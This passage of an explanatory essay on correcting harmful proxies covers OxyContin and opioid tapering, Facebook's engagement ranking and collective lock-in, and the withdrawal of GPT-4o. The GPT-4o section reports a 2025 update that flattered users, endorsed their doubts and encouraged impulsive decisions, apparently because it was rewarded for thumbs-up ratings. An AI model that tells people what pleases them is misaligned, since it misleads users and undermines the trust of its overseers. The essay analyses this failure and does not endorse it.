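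Other explanations fit the timing less well. A 2016 medical review argued that policies such as the new tablets were not the main cause, because heroin use had begun to rise before 2010. Alpert, Powell and Pacula accept that deaths rose slightly from 2007, but point out that this cannot explain the sharp change in 2010. Florida was also closing clinics that supplied opioids to customers from many other states, but most of that campaign took effect in the second half of 2011. Evans and colleagues estimate that it explains at most a quarter of the rise in heroin deaths in the states that had relied on those clinics.

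Neither study found that the new tablets reduced overdose deaths overall. Each prescription opioid death they prevented seems to have been replaced by a heroin death, though deaths did fall in states with high oxycodone use but little heroin. The new tablets may also have kept some people from starting to misuse OxyContin. Evans and colleagues think the total number of people misusing opioids probably fell, but they calculate that in the long run the new tablets might prevent only about 120 deaths a year. Fentanyl later made heroin more dangerous, and deaths from synthetic opioids grew faster in states where OxyContin had been more widespread.

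The new tablets benefited Purdue commercially. In April 2013, when patents on the original version were expiring, the FDA allowed the company to advertise the new one as harder to abuse and refused, on safety grounds, to approve cheaper copies of the old one. As with DuPont's substitutes for CFCs, the company could profit from the correction, which happened quickly but did not remove all of the harm.

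### Cutting patients' doses

Most people who took OxyContin on prescription did not switch to heroin, but many were affected by later efforts to reduce opioid prescribing. In 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to reduce a patient's opioid dose when its benefits no longer outweighed its harms. Some states and health systems turned this advice into strict dose limits with few exceptions, regardless of a patient's individual risk. Prescribing fell, but some doctors reduced doses quickly or stopped treating patients who needed high doses.

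Reducing a dose in steps is called tapering. Alicia Agnoli and other researchers in California reported in 2021 that patients had more overdoses and mental-health crises after tapering. *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering* (Fenton, Magnan and colleagues, 2022), by the same group, followed patients for longer. It compared 19,377 patients' records from before tapering with their records from the second year after it began. The rate of overdose or withdrawal was 57% higher in the later period, and that of mental-health crises was 52% higher.

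The risk also seems to depend on how long someone has taken opioids. In a 2020 study of American veterans, Oliva and colleagues compared patients who stopped with patients who continued. Stopping was associated with 1.67 times the risk of death from overdose or suicide among those treated for 30 days or less, and 6.77 times the risk among those treated for more than 400 days. *Gender Differences in Depression and Sex Hormones*, a study of pain patients in Taiwan, cites these figures in criticising guidelines that contain little advice on preventing suicide during tapering.

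All these studies are vulnerable to confounding, in which a third factor affects both the treatment and the outcome. Doctors often reduce a dose because a patient is drinking heavily, becoming depressed or showing signs of addiction. Such patients might have overdosed more often even without the taper, and a simple comparison would then make the taper appear to cause risks that came before it.

Fenton and colleagues partly address this objection by comparing patients with their own past, which controls for differences between patients that stay constant, such as a long history of illness. The comparison cannot account for the effects of a problem that began around the time of the taper and was the reason for it.

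*Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* addresses the objection differently, by including only patients on stable doses who showed no evidence of misuse. It covers 415,123 treatment periods among nearly 200,000 people. Tapering was still associated with more overdoses or suicides, but the absolute increase was small. Abrupt stopping made no statistically significant difference, which is surprising if sudden withdrawal is the main danger. This result counts against a simple rule that faster reduction is always worse, though it does not show that stopping suddenly is safe.

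Results also differ between groups of patients. *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose*, a 2022 study from British Columbia, found that stopping was associated with more overdoses, especially in people diagnosed with opioid addiction. But among people with that diagnosis who had not recently received medication for it, tapering was associated with fewer overdoses. *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* (2025) covers patients who had only recently begun long-term treatment at higher doses. Tapering within three months was associated with fewer overdoses over the following year, and initial dose reductions of 20 to 40% were associated with a 60% lower risk.

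These disagreements are hard to settle because nobody randomly assigned patients to taper or continue. Dhillon, Gou and colleagues, in *Does Opioid Tapering Reduce Long-Term Opioid-Related Harms*, found 15 observational studies with 826,726 participants and judged that 10 of them had adjusted appropriately for other factors. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that cutting doses automatically makes patients safer, but it doesn't show how many of the deaths after a taper were caused by the taper.

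### Why the pace of correction matters

When the supply of an opioid such as OxyContin stops suddenly, a dependent patient's body cannot adjust fast enough. The patient may go into withdrawal, have severe pain again or look for an illegal substitute. Tolerance also falls after a break, so a dose that was once ordinary can become fatal. Physical dependence makes losing an opioid more dangerous than, say, losing a chatbot one is attached to.

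In the invented example of the recommendation system, correction causes the principal a fixed loss and immediately returns the world to its best state. Neither assumption holds for opioids. The harm depends on how the correction is carried out, and most of it falls on patients rather than on the shareholders who received the profits. The manufacturer can also truthfully argue against correction by pointing to patients who would be worse off without its product, even if its own marketing made them dependent.

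Delay also does harm, because more people become dependent while marketing continues. Promotion can be stopped and unnecessary new prescriptions restricted quickly, since people who have never taken the drug won't go through withdrawal. Patients who already depend on it need more time and other treatment. The 2010 tablets and the strict dose limits after 2016 changed the supply for existing users, who were not guaranteed either. The same changes would probably have done less harm if addiction treatment had been easy to get, though no study has tested this.

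In 2019 the FDA warned that suddenly stopping opioids had led to serious withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide. CDC (2022), which replaced the 2016 guideline, sets out the risks of stopping as well as those of continuing. It cites one study in which a sustained stop was associated with about half the risk of overdose, and another in which stopping was associated with fewer overdoses but more suicides. It advises doctors to agree on gradual reductions with their patients and to avoid stopping abruptly unless there is a threat to life. For people who have taken opioids for a year or more, it suggests that cuts of 10% a month or less are likely to be easier to tolerate than faster ones. The CDC says that nobody should apply the guideline as a fixed limit.

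### The end of Purdue

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019 while facing thousands of lawsuits. In 2021 a court approved a plan under which the Sackler family would pay $4.3 billion and receive lifelong protection from lawsuits over opioids. Several states appealed, and in 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a later version five to four because bankruptcy could not give the family such protection. The states then negotiated a new settlement worth at least $7.4 billion, of which the family is to pay at least $6.5 billion, and anyone who refuses the money can still sue the family.

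The settlement took effect on 1 May 2026, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces Purdue Pharma to Dissolve Today* (2026). The Sacklers were due to pay more than $1.5 billion that day and the rest over the following 15 years. They may never sell opioids in the United States again. KTVU's *$7.4 billion Purdue Pharma, Sackler family opioid settlement now in effect* reports that a judge sentenced the company to $5.5 billion in criminal penalties shortly before the settlement took effect. Between 2008 and 2018 the family received $10.7 billion from Purdue, though nearly half went to taxes.

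Most of the settlement money goes to states and local governments. The plan sets aside $865 million for individuals, who can receive at most about $16,000 each. Claimants must show that they took Purdue's opioids on prescription and that the drugs harmed them. Finance News Network reports that many are frustrated by the obstacles to payment.

A new company, Knoa Pharma, took over Purdue's factories. The settlement let it go on making opioids, because some patients need them, but barred it from marketing them and appointed an independent monitor. It also has to sell, at or below cost, medicines that reverse overdoses and treat addiction. The states have changed the company's objective while keeping the drug available. This correction is gentler than withdrawing the product, and it came 30 years after OxyContin's launch.

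Parts of the settlement were still in dispute in late 2026. On 9 October, Geoghegan (2026) reported in *Judge Backs Purdue Trusts, Orders Sackler Filings Withdrawn* that a New York bankruptcy judge had ruled that members of the Sackler family broke the settlement's terms, and had ordered them to end litigation in state courts and challenges over a property in Connecticut. Two weeks later, the trust handling Purdue's bankruptcy returned to court to oppose what it called further attempts by Richard S. Sackler and his wife, Lin Gao, to block parts of the plan, according to *Purdue Trusts Say Sackler Bid Again Destabilizes Ch. 11 Plan* (Zigterman, 2026).

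## Facebook's engagement ranking: users who stay because others stay

Facebook, Meta's free social network, earns nearly all its money from advertisements. Someone who quits alone may lose touch with friends who stay, and each of those friends has the same reason to stay.

Users spend most of their time on Facebook reading the feed, a personal list of posts from friends, groups and organisations. A ranking system orders the posts. Its proxy is engagement, which means likes, comments, shares and other actions that Facebook can count.

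### How the feed scores a post

According to *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021), written by three Facebook managers, more than a thousand posts may be waiting when someone logs in. A simple model first narrows them to about 500. More powerful models then predict how likely the user is to like, comment on or share each post, and the system combines these predictions into one score. It then adjusts the order so that, for example, the user does not see several videos in a row. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes much the same steps. The system's signals include how often someone has watched a video for more than 30 seconds in the past two weeks, and how often they have scrolled quickly past a particular friend's posts.

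In simplified form, the score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

where p is the predicted probability that the user takes action k, and w is the weight that the company gives to that action. Suppose that a like is worth 1 point and a long comment 30. A friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a long comment, so it scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A post insulting the user's home town has only a 2% chance of a like but a 5% chance of a long comment, so it scores 0.02 + 1.5 = 1.52 and appears first. The user may write that comment in anger and wish they had never seen the post.

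Lada and her co-authors call the real objective long-term value. Engagement is still a reasonable proxy for it, because people often comment on things they care about. Facebook asks some users whether a post was worth their time, and uses the answers to decide how much each action counts. This should make the score better than a simple count of clicks. But people answer surveys about only a tiny fraction of what they see, whereas the system constantly records their clicks.

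The feed's early benefit was convenience. Before Facebook introduced it in 2006, users had to visit each friend's page to find out what was new. As they added friends and joined more groups, ranking also saved them from searching through hundreds of posts.

The network as a whole may not have begun with a purely beneficial phase. Facebook opened to one American college after another between 2004 and 2006, so *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) could compare colleges that already had it with colleges that did not. The paper found that students' mental health got worse after Facebook arrived, probably because students compared themselves unfavourably with others. Engagement ranking can't explain this result, because most of these colleges joined before the feed existed.

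### The 2018 change and the fixes Facebook declined

In late 2017 Facebook users were liking, commenting and resharing less, according to internal documents described in Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Facebook's staff never fully explained the decline, but they suspected that professionally made videos were crowding out posts by ordinary people. They feared that users might eventually leave.

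In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the feed would prioritise interactions with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than talking to others, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Facebook called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. At this stage, concern for users and for the business supported the same change. An employee said in an internal training video that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them".

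The results became public in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used them to reconstruct the change in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or message earned 30, with adjustments for how well the people knew each other.

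The change did some good. Time on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, and those posts were also more trustworthy. But the system also weighted reshares heavily, and Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among them.

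Publishers and political parties adapted to the new scores. The head of the online publisher BuzzFeed complained that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. Managers of one Polish party's social media accounts estimated that the change had raised the negative share of their posts from 50% to 80%. Parties in Spain, Taiwan and India had similar complaints.

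These witnesses had an interest in blaming Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own attacks. Facebook's user surveys that summer are better evidence, because the answers came from the people the feed was supposed to serve. Many of them said their feeds had got worse.

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Other staff focused on a part of the ranking that promoted posts likely to attract comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. Weakening it reduced the spread of false content in early tests, and Facebook made the change for civic and health posts in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. She wrote in an April 2020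 memo that he was open to testing this, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend replacing a proxy at regular intervals. Facebook had replaced its proxy in 2018, accepting some loss of viewing time in exchange for more interaction. Two years later, protecting the new proxy had become a reason to reject further corrections. Facebook made nearly all of its $86 billion revenue in 2020 by selling users' attention to advertisers, so a fall in engagement threatened the whole business.

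Fortune (2021) reported that Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of policy management, denied that the company had ever put engagement ahead of safety. The change to civic and health posts partly supports her denial, as does Facebook's announcement in August 2021 that it would put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. The 2020 memo is hard to reconcile with such a broad denial, but it is one manager's account of a meeting and does not show how much harm the wider fix would have prevented.

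### Why a dissatisfied user may stay

*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) explains how switching costs change the way firms compete. Firms offer new customers bargains because those customers will bring in profits for years. Once customers find it hard to leave, the firm can charge them more. For example, a printer company may sell its printers at a loss and make its money on ink.

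In the simplest models this does no harm, because competition makes firms' initial offers generous enough to compensate customers for the high prices that follow. But Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, explain why competition usually works less well. Firms may waste money on marketing instead of passing it on to customers. They also have less reason to compete for one another's existing customers, and a new rival has trouble attracting enough of them to survive.

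The standard version of Facebook is free, so users are later made worse off in ways other than price, such as more advertising or a worse feed. Someone who joined in 2008 could not get a promise about what the feed would look like ten years later. By then they might have years of photos and several hundred friends on the site.

The photos are an individual switching cost, because a user could in principle copy them and leave, but the friends are harder to move. A network effect makes a product more valuable to each user as more people use it, so people have a reason to choose what others have already chosen. Early choices therefore constrain later users, and Farrell and Klemperer call the result "collective switching costs".

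When users stay because others stay, a product can keep them even if they would all prefer that nobody had it. Suppose that every student at a college uses the same app, and that contact with friends on it is worth $5 a month to each student. A student who didn't have the app while the others did would miss most invitations, a loss of $20 a month. If nobody had it, students would make their arrangements another way, and each would neither gain nor lose. The app's ranking system wastes students' time and annoys them, which costs each student h dollars a month.

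| Cost of the ranking (h) | Each student's position if everyone stays | Position of one student who leaves alone | Each student's position if everyone leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5 | –$20 | $0 |
| $5 | $0 | –$20 | $0 |
| $10 | –$5 | –$20 | $0 |
| $25 | –$20 | –$20 | $0 |

The students would be better off without the app once h is above $5, but nobody gains by leaving alone until h is above $25. Between $5 and $25, the company can keep making the app worse without losing users. The students came to depend on it while h was low and the app was useful.

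The example also shows how many students would have to leave together. Let X be the share of other students on the app, and suppose contact and missed invitations are both proportional to X. A user then gets 5X − h, and a non-user gets −20X. If h is $10, using the app is better when 5X − 10 > −20X, which means X is above 0.4. So if a tenth of the students quit, they will want to come back, but if more than 60% quit together, the rest will want to quit too.

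Real networks are less secure than this one. MySpace was the largest social network in the United States until Facebook overtook it in 2009, even though MySpace's users had friends there too. People can use two networks at once and move gradually, so they don't all have to leave together. Klemperer also notes that a firm with many tied customers tends to concentrate on profiting from them, which leaves room for a rival that wants only new ones. That fits the growth of Snapchat and TikTok among teenagers, who had less history on Facebook to give up.

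### Paying people to leave

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens to people who quit Facebook while others stay. The researchers recruited users through Facebook advertisements and offered a randomly chosen group about $100 each to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2018. More than 1,600 people took part in the main comparison. Those who quit spent more time watching television alone and more time with friends and family. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and were slightly happier.

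After the experiment, the people who had quit used Facebook less than the others and asked for less money to give it up again. Some of them had apparently overestimated how much they would miss it. But their mood improved only slightly, by about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ from one another). In 2025, a team that included Allcott published the results of a much larger experiment, run around the 2020 election, which found even smaller improvements from quitting Facebook or Instagram.

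These experiments could not show what people would gain if their friends left too. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students about that directly. They separate two quantities that the usual methods treat as the same. Let u(1, X) be the value of using an app when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) the value of not using it. An individual's surplus compares using the app with leaving alone:

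$$u(1,X) - u(0,X)$$

The product market surplus compares using the app with a world in which nobody does:

$$u(1,X) - u(0,0)$$

A person is in a product market trap if the first quantity is positive and the second is negative. In the invented example with h at $10, these are $15 and −$5. An economist who asked only what payment a student would need to quit the app while others stayed would conclude that the app made students better off.

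The TikTok experiment took place in July 2023 and the Instagram one in August and September. Students chose between keeping their account and deactivating it for four weeks in exchange for various sums. They knew a computer would set the actual offer, so asking for more than the least they would accept could not raise the payment and might lose them a deal they wanted. In a test, 87% understood that asking for more would not help them.

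The experimenters first asked each student to put a monetary value on quitting Facebook alone. They then asked about quitting when all the other participants at the same university had also received an offer to quit. Finally, they asked whether the student would need to be paid, or would pay, to have every participant's account deactivated, including their own.

| Average for four weeks | TikTok (371 users) | Instagram (235 users) |
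|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| Quitting after the others receive an offer to quit | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| Everyone quitting together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Share who put a negative value on the app's existence | 60% | 46% |

Non-users disliked the apps even more. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 83% of students without TikTok would pay something to have it deactivated on their campus. For Instagram the figure was 56%, but only 25 non-users answered. Among users who would rather the apps did not exist, the most common reason they gave for still using them was fear of missing out (76% for Instagram and 40% for TikTok).

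The students in the deactivation study don't represent all users. They were all undergraduates and mostly female, and only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who were asked agreed to take part. People who cannot imagine a month without an app were probably more likely to refuse. Even so, 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part.

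The students may also have doubted that a collective deactivation would happen. It required the experimenters to recruit two-thirds of a university, while the company that supplied the participants had signed up, on average, only 7% of the undergraduates at these universities. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance at about 45%, which seems optimistic. But the students who thought the plan more likely gave more negative values, which is the opposite of what we would expect if disbelief had produced the result.

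The survey answers for TikTok fit this pattern less well. Although 60% of its users would have paid for everyone on campus to go without it for a month, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. To check that students weren't just hostile to phones, the experimenters repeated the study with map apps. The average value of those apps stayed positive, and only 5% of participants wanted a world without them.

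The middle row of the table suggests that a group that quits might not stay away. In the invented example, nobody wants to return once everyone has left. But most of the real students still wanted payment to quit after their fellow students had been offered a chance to quit. Many of their friends were at other universities, and some classmates would have refused the offer, so they were imagining a smaller network rather than an empty one. An agreement to leave would therefore probably need a way to stop people from returning.

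In early January 2025, when a US law was about to ban TikTok, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues asked 900 young American TikTok users to value other apps in two situations, one in which they alone left TikTok and one in which the ban took effect for everyone (*Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, 2025). The users valued Instagram, YouTube and Snapchat more if everyone lost TikTok than if only they left. Snapchat became more attractive on balance only under the ban, probably because friends would be moving there too.

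The same researchers followed more than 800 University of Chicago students who agreed to limit TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. The students spent 86% of the time they saved on other social apps, compared with between 9% and 41% in earlier experiments in which people quit alone. The new figure is uncertain because the study had no randomly chosen control group, but it suggests that people who leave an app together may mainly move to another. Bursztyn also has a commercial interest in collective breaks from social media, as founder and chief executive of Nomo, a company that organises them.

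### What happens when the feed changes

If people stay on Facebook because their friends do, improving the feed might help them more than making it easier to leave. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports the largest experiment on changing the feed's ranking, which found little effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 US presidential election, the researchers worked with Meta to show the newest posts first to a randomly chosen group for three months, drawing on samples of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users.

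People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts, but on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The change had no detectable effect on their political knowledge or their hostility towards the other party. In a companion study, the team removed reshared posts from some people's feeds. Those people saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about the news, but they were no less polarised.

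These results count strongly against the idea that engagement ranking quickly turns individual users into extremists. They also show that the ranking system was useful for filtering out some untrustworthy material. However, Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that these measures made the ordinary feed less harmful than usual, which would have reduced the difference between the two groups.

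The experiments also changed only some people's feeds and left everyone else's as they were. A Polish party that posts attacks because the ranking rewards them will not stop when a few thousand Americans switch to a chronological feed. If the worst effect of the 2018 change was on what publishers and politicians wrote, experiments on individual users would miss most of it. Asking people what they would need in order to quit alone has the same weakness.

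Later experiments, all on Twitter (now X), found clearer effects. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Smitha Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose for people with the newest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm selected more posts that were angry or hostile to political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts it picked for them, so engagement was a poor guide to what they wanted, at least in politics.

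Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested a different ranking without needing the company's permission. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* describes a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, the extension moved such posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 volunteers. Seeing fewer of them made volunteers feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel cooler by a similar amount.

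In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their opinions on several current issues became more conservative. The opinions of users who moved the other way did not become less conservative. This seems to be partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed.

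This may also help explain why Guess and colleagues found so little. They took the algorithm away from people who had already used it for years, and some of its effects may have persisted after it was gone. But X under Elon Musk in 2023 was very different from Facebook in 2020, so this explanation is speculative.

### Attempts to correct Meta

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Facebook in December 2020, arguing that the company had protected a monopoly in "personal social networking" by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It asked the court to undo both purchases. On 18 November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled for the company, by then renamed Meta. He found that people could reasonably substitute TikTok and YouTube for Meta's apps, and that the FTC had not shown that Meta currently held a monopoly, whether or not it had held one earlier. By then, Americans spent only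 17% of their Facebook time looking at posts from friends. The FTC filed a notice of appeal in January 2026.

Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues found that rival apps look like better substitutes when many people move together than when one person does, which gives the ruling some support. But this doesn't help a user who wants to leave while others stay. The court could be right that TikTok competes with Facebook even if many users of both feel unable to quit.

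Separating Instagram and WhatsApp from Meta would not in itself have made it easier for users to switch to another network. The new owners might have competed harder on privacy or the quality of the feed, but anyone who quit Instagram would still have left their friends behind.

In 2026 juries began to hear cases about harm to young users. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs focused on the apps' design, including endless feeds and autoplaying videos. In March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who had used their apps since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. Snap and TikTok had settled with her before the trial. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts.

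Meta can easily afford either sum, but thousands of similar claims were pending. If enough of them succeed, features that raise engagement could cost the company more than they earn, which would give it a financial reason to change the proxy. The lawsuits may benefit people who stay, which corresponds to lowering h in the example, but they do not make leaving easier.

European law comes closest to making it easier for users to leave. Since March 2024 the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Meta to let smaller messaging services connect to WhatsApp and Messenger if they ask, which is called interoperability. Someone who leaves WhatsApp for a connected service could still exchange messages with friends who use WhatsApp. In November 2025 Meta announced the first such connections in Europe, with two little-known services, BirdyChat and Haiket. Larger rivals such as Signal had declined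 because they feared that connecting would weaken their users' privacy.

The duty to connect applies to messages but not to Facebook's or Instagram's feeds, so it does not reduce the network effect studied here. The Act also lets users transfer their data to other services, which makes it easier for an individual to leave but does not move their friends. In the United States, the proposed ACCESS Act would require interoperability between large online communication services. Senators reintroduced it in May 2025 after earlier versions failed, and it was still in committee a year later.

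Farrell and Klemperer favour policies that promote compatibility, because dominant firms gain too much from keeping their networks closed. Requiring a compatible feed would raise harder questions than requiring compatible messages. A post may show a friend's photo and other people's comments, and somebody would have to decide whether a rival service could copy these without the consent of the friend and the commenters.

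A different European law, the Digital Services Act, requires large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling their users. This lets people avoid engagement ranking without leaving their friends. In October 2025 a Dutch court found that Facebook and Instagram made this option too hard to find and kept switching users back to the profiled feed. It ordered Meta to respect users' choice. Outside Europe, Facebook also offers a chronological view of posts from accounts users follow, but they have to select it.

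Governments can also make a whole group leave at once. In December 2025, Australia began barring children under 16 from having accounts on the main social media platforms. A child who quits alone may lose touch with classmates, but loses much less if the whole class has to quit. The law can work this way only if most children obey it. In the invented example, an app that still had half the class would draw the others back.

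TikTok, which had more than 170 million American users, shut down in the United States on 18 January 2025, the day before a ban on national security grounds was due to take effect. It came back after about 14 hours. On 20 January President Trump delayed enforcement of the ban, and late that year TikTok's owner agreed to transfer control of the American business to US investors.

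## GPT-4o: a chatbot whose users had its withdrawal reversed

GPT-4o is an AI model that OpenAI released in May 2024 and used as the default in its chatbot, ChatGPT, for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with a newer model, GPT-5. Users protested, and a day later the company promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers. It stayed in ChatGPT for another six months.

Unlike Facebook's users, any of GPT-4o's users could have moved to a rival chatbot without needing others to move too. But they would have lost the model itself, which some had spent months fitting into their work and others regarded as a friend. OpenAI had trained its models partly on users' approval, so it is hard to tell whether people were loyal to GPT-4o because it helped them or because it pleased them.

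### How ratings can reward agreement

In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a language model so that it gives more answers that score highly on reward signals. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. These ratings are a useful proxy for quality, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people click within moments of reading, and someone whose business plan is encouraged may not find out for a year whether the encouragement was justified. A model can therefore earn good ratings by agreeing with people, a fault known as sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as tailoring answers to win people's approval instead of making the answers better.

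Suppose a user describes a poor business plan, and the model could give a frank or a flattering reply. The main reward is higher for the frank reply, but users' ratings are higher for the flattering one.

| | Main reward | User rating | Total if ratings count for 10% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank reply | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Flattering reply | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

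Developers could raise the weight on ratings to a third of the total without changing which reply scores highest. Above that, the flattering reply wins, and training pushes the model towards flattery every time a similar case comes up.

Real ratings do seem to favour agreement. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI developer, studied thousands of cases in which people had chosen between two answers. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose.

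### The update that OpenAI withdrew within days

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI watched early usage and users' reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

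OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explained that the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data. One was an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so the exact contribution of the clicks is uncertain.

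Before OpenAI released the update, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who were given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable figures and released it.

The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of evidence it had just added to the training, so a model that had learned to win approval would score well on that measure. The expert testers were more useful because they could judge an answer by something other than whether they enjoyed it.

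Correcting the update was easy because OpenAI still had the earlier version, and hardly anyone could have come to depend on a model that was four days old. The company promised to stop a release over faults in a model's personality, even when the evidence was a tester's impression. But its staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in the version of GPT-4o that it restored, and people went on using that model until August.

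### The withdrawal in August 2025

When GPT-5 arrived, OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without a transition period. Old conversations opened in the new model. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) explained that OpenAI wanted to replace a confusing menu of models with GPT-5, which would automatically choose a suitable model for each request. Many people had never touched the menu and were still using the year-old default.

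Some people objected for practical reasons. They used GPT-4o for creative writing, role-play and long conversations, and one user had assigned different models to brainstorming, logic, research and prose. Others described something closer to grief. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. On a forum for people in relationships with AI, one user said talking to GPT-5 felt like cheating.

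OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit on 8 August that the company would restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users, but not for those on the free plan, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. He also admitted that suddenly removing models users depended on for work had been a mistake, according to Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025).

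It is debatable whether removing GPT-4o counts as a correction. OpenAI had said days earlier that the model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and later that month it reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental-health emergencies. Replacing the model should therefore have reduced some harm. But the company also wanted a simpler product, and safety was probably not its main reason for the change, since it gave the old model back to anyone who paid $20 a month.

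### Removal in February 2026

In September 2025 OpenAI began to limit the restored model by letting ChatGPT switch to another one when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional subjects, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This protected some vulnerable users without removing GPT-4o, but it angered people who valued the model for those conversations.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The company said it had used the feedback from August to improve the personality of its newer models, and that users could now adjust how warm and enthusiastic those models were.

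The figure of 0.1% makes the remaining demand look smaller than it was, because most people used the free plan and could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in 2025, so 0.1% could be 800,000 people, though OpenAI did not say how many people its percentage represented.

Users protested again. During a live podcast with Altman in early February, a host told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in. Altman did not address its retirement directly, but said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept" (Fortune, 2026). This time OpenAI kept to its retirement date, although business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT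 models*.

Developers can still use a version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but not the one that most of the protesters knew. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that matched ChatGPT's, and that the newest remaining version dates from November 2024.

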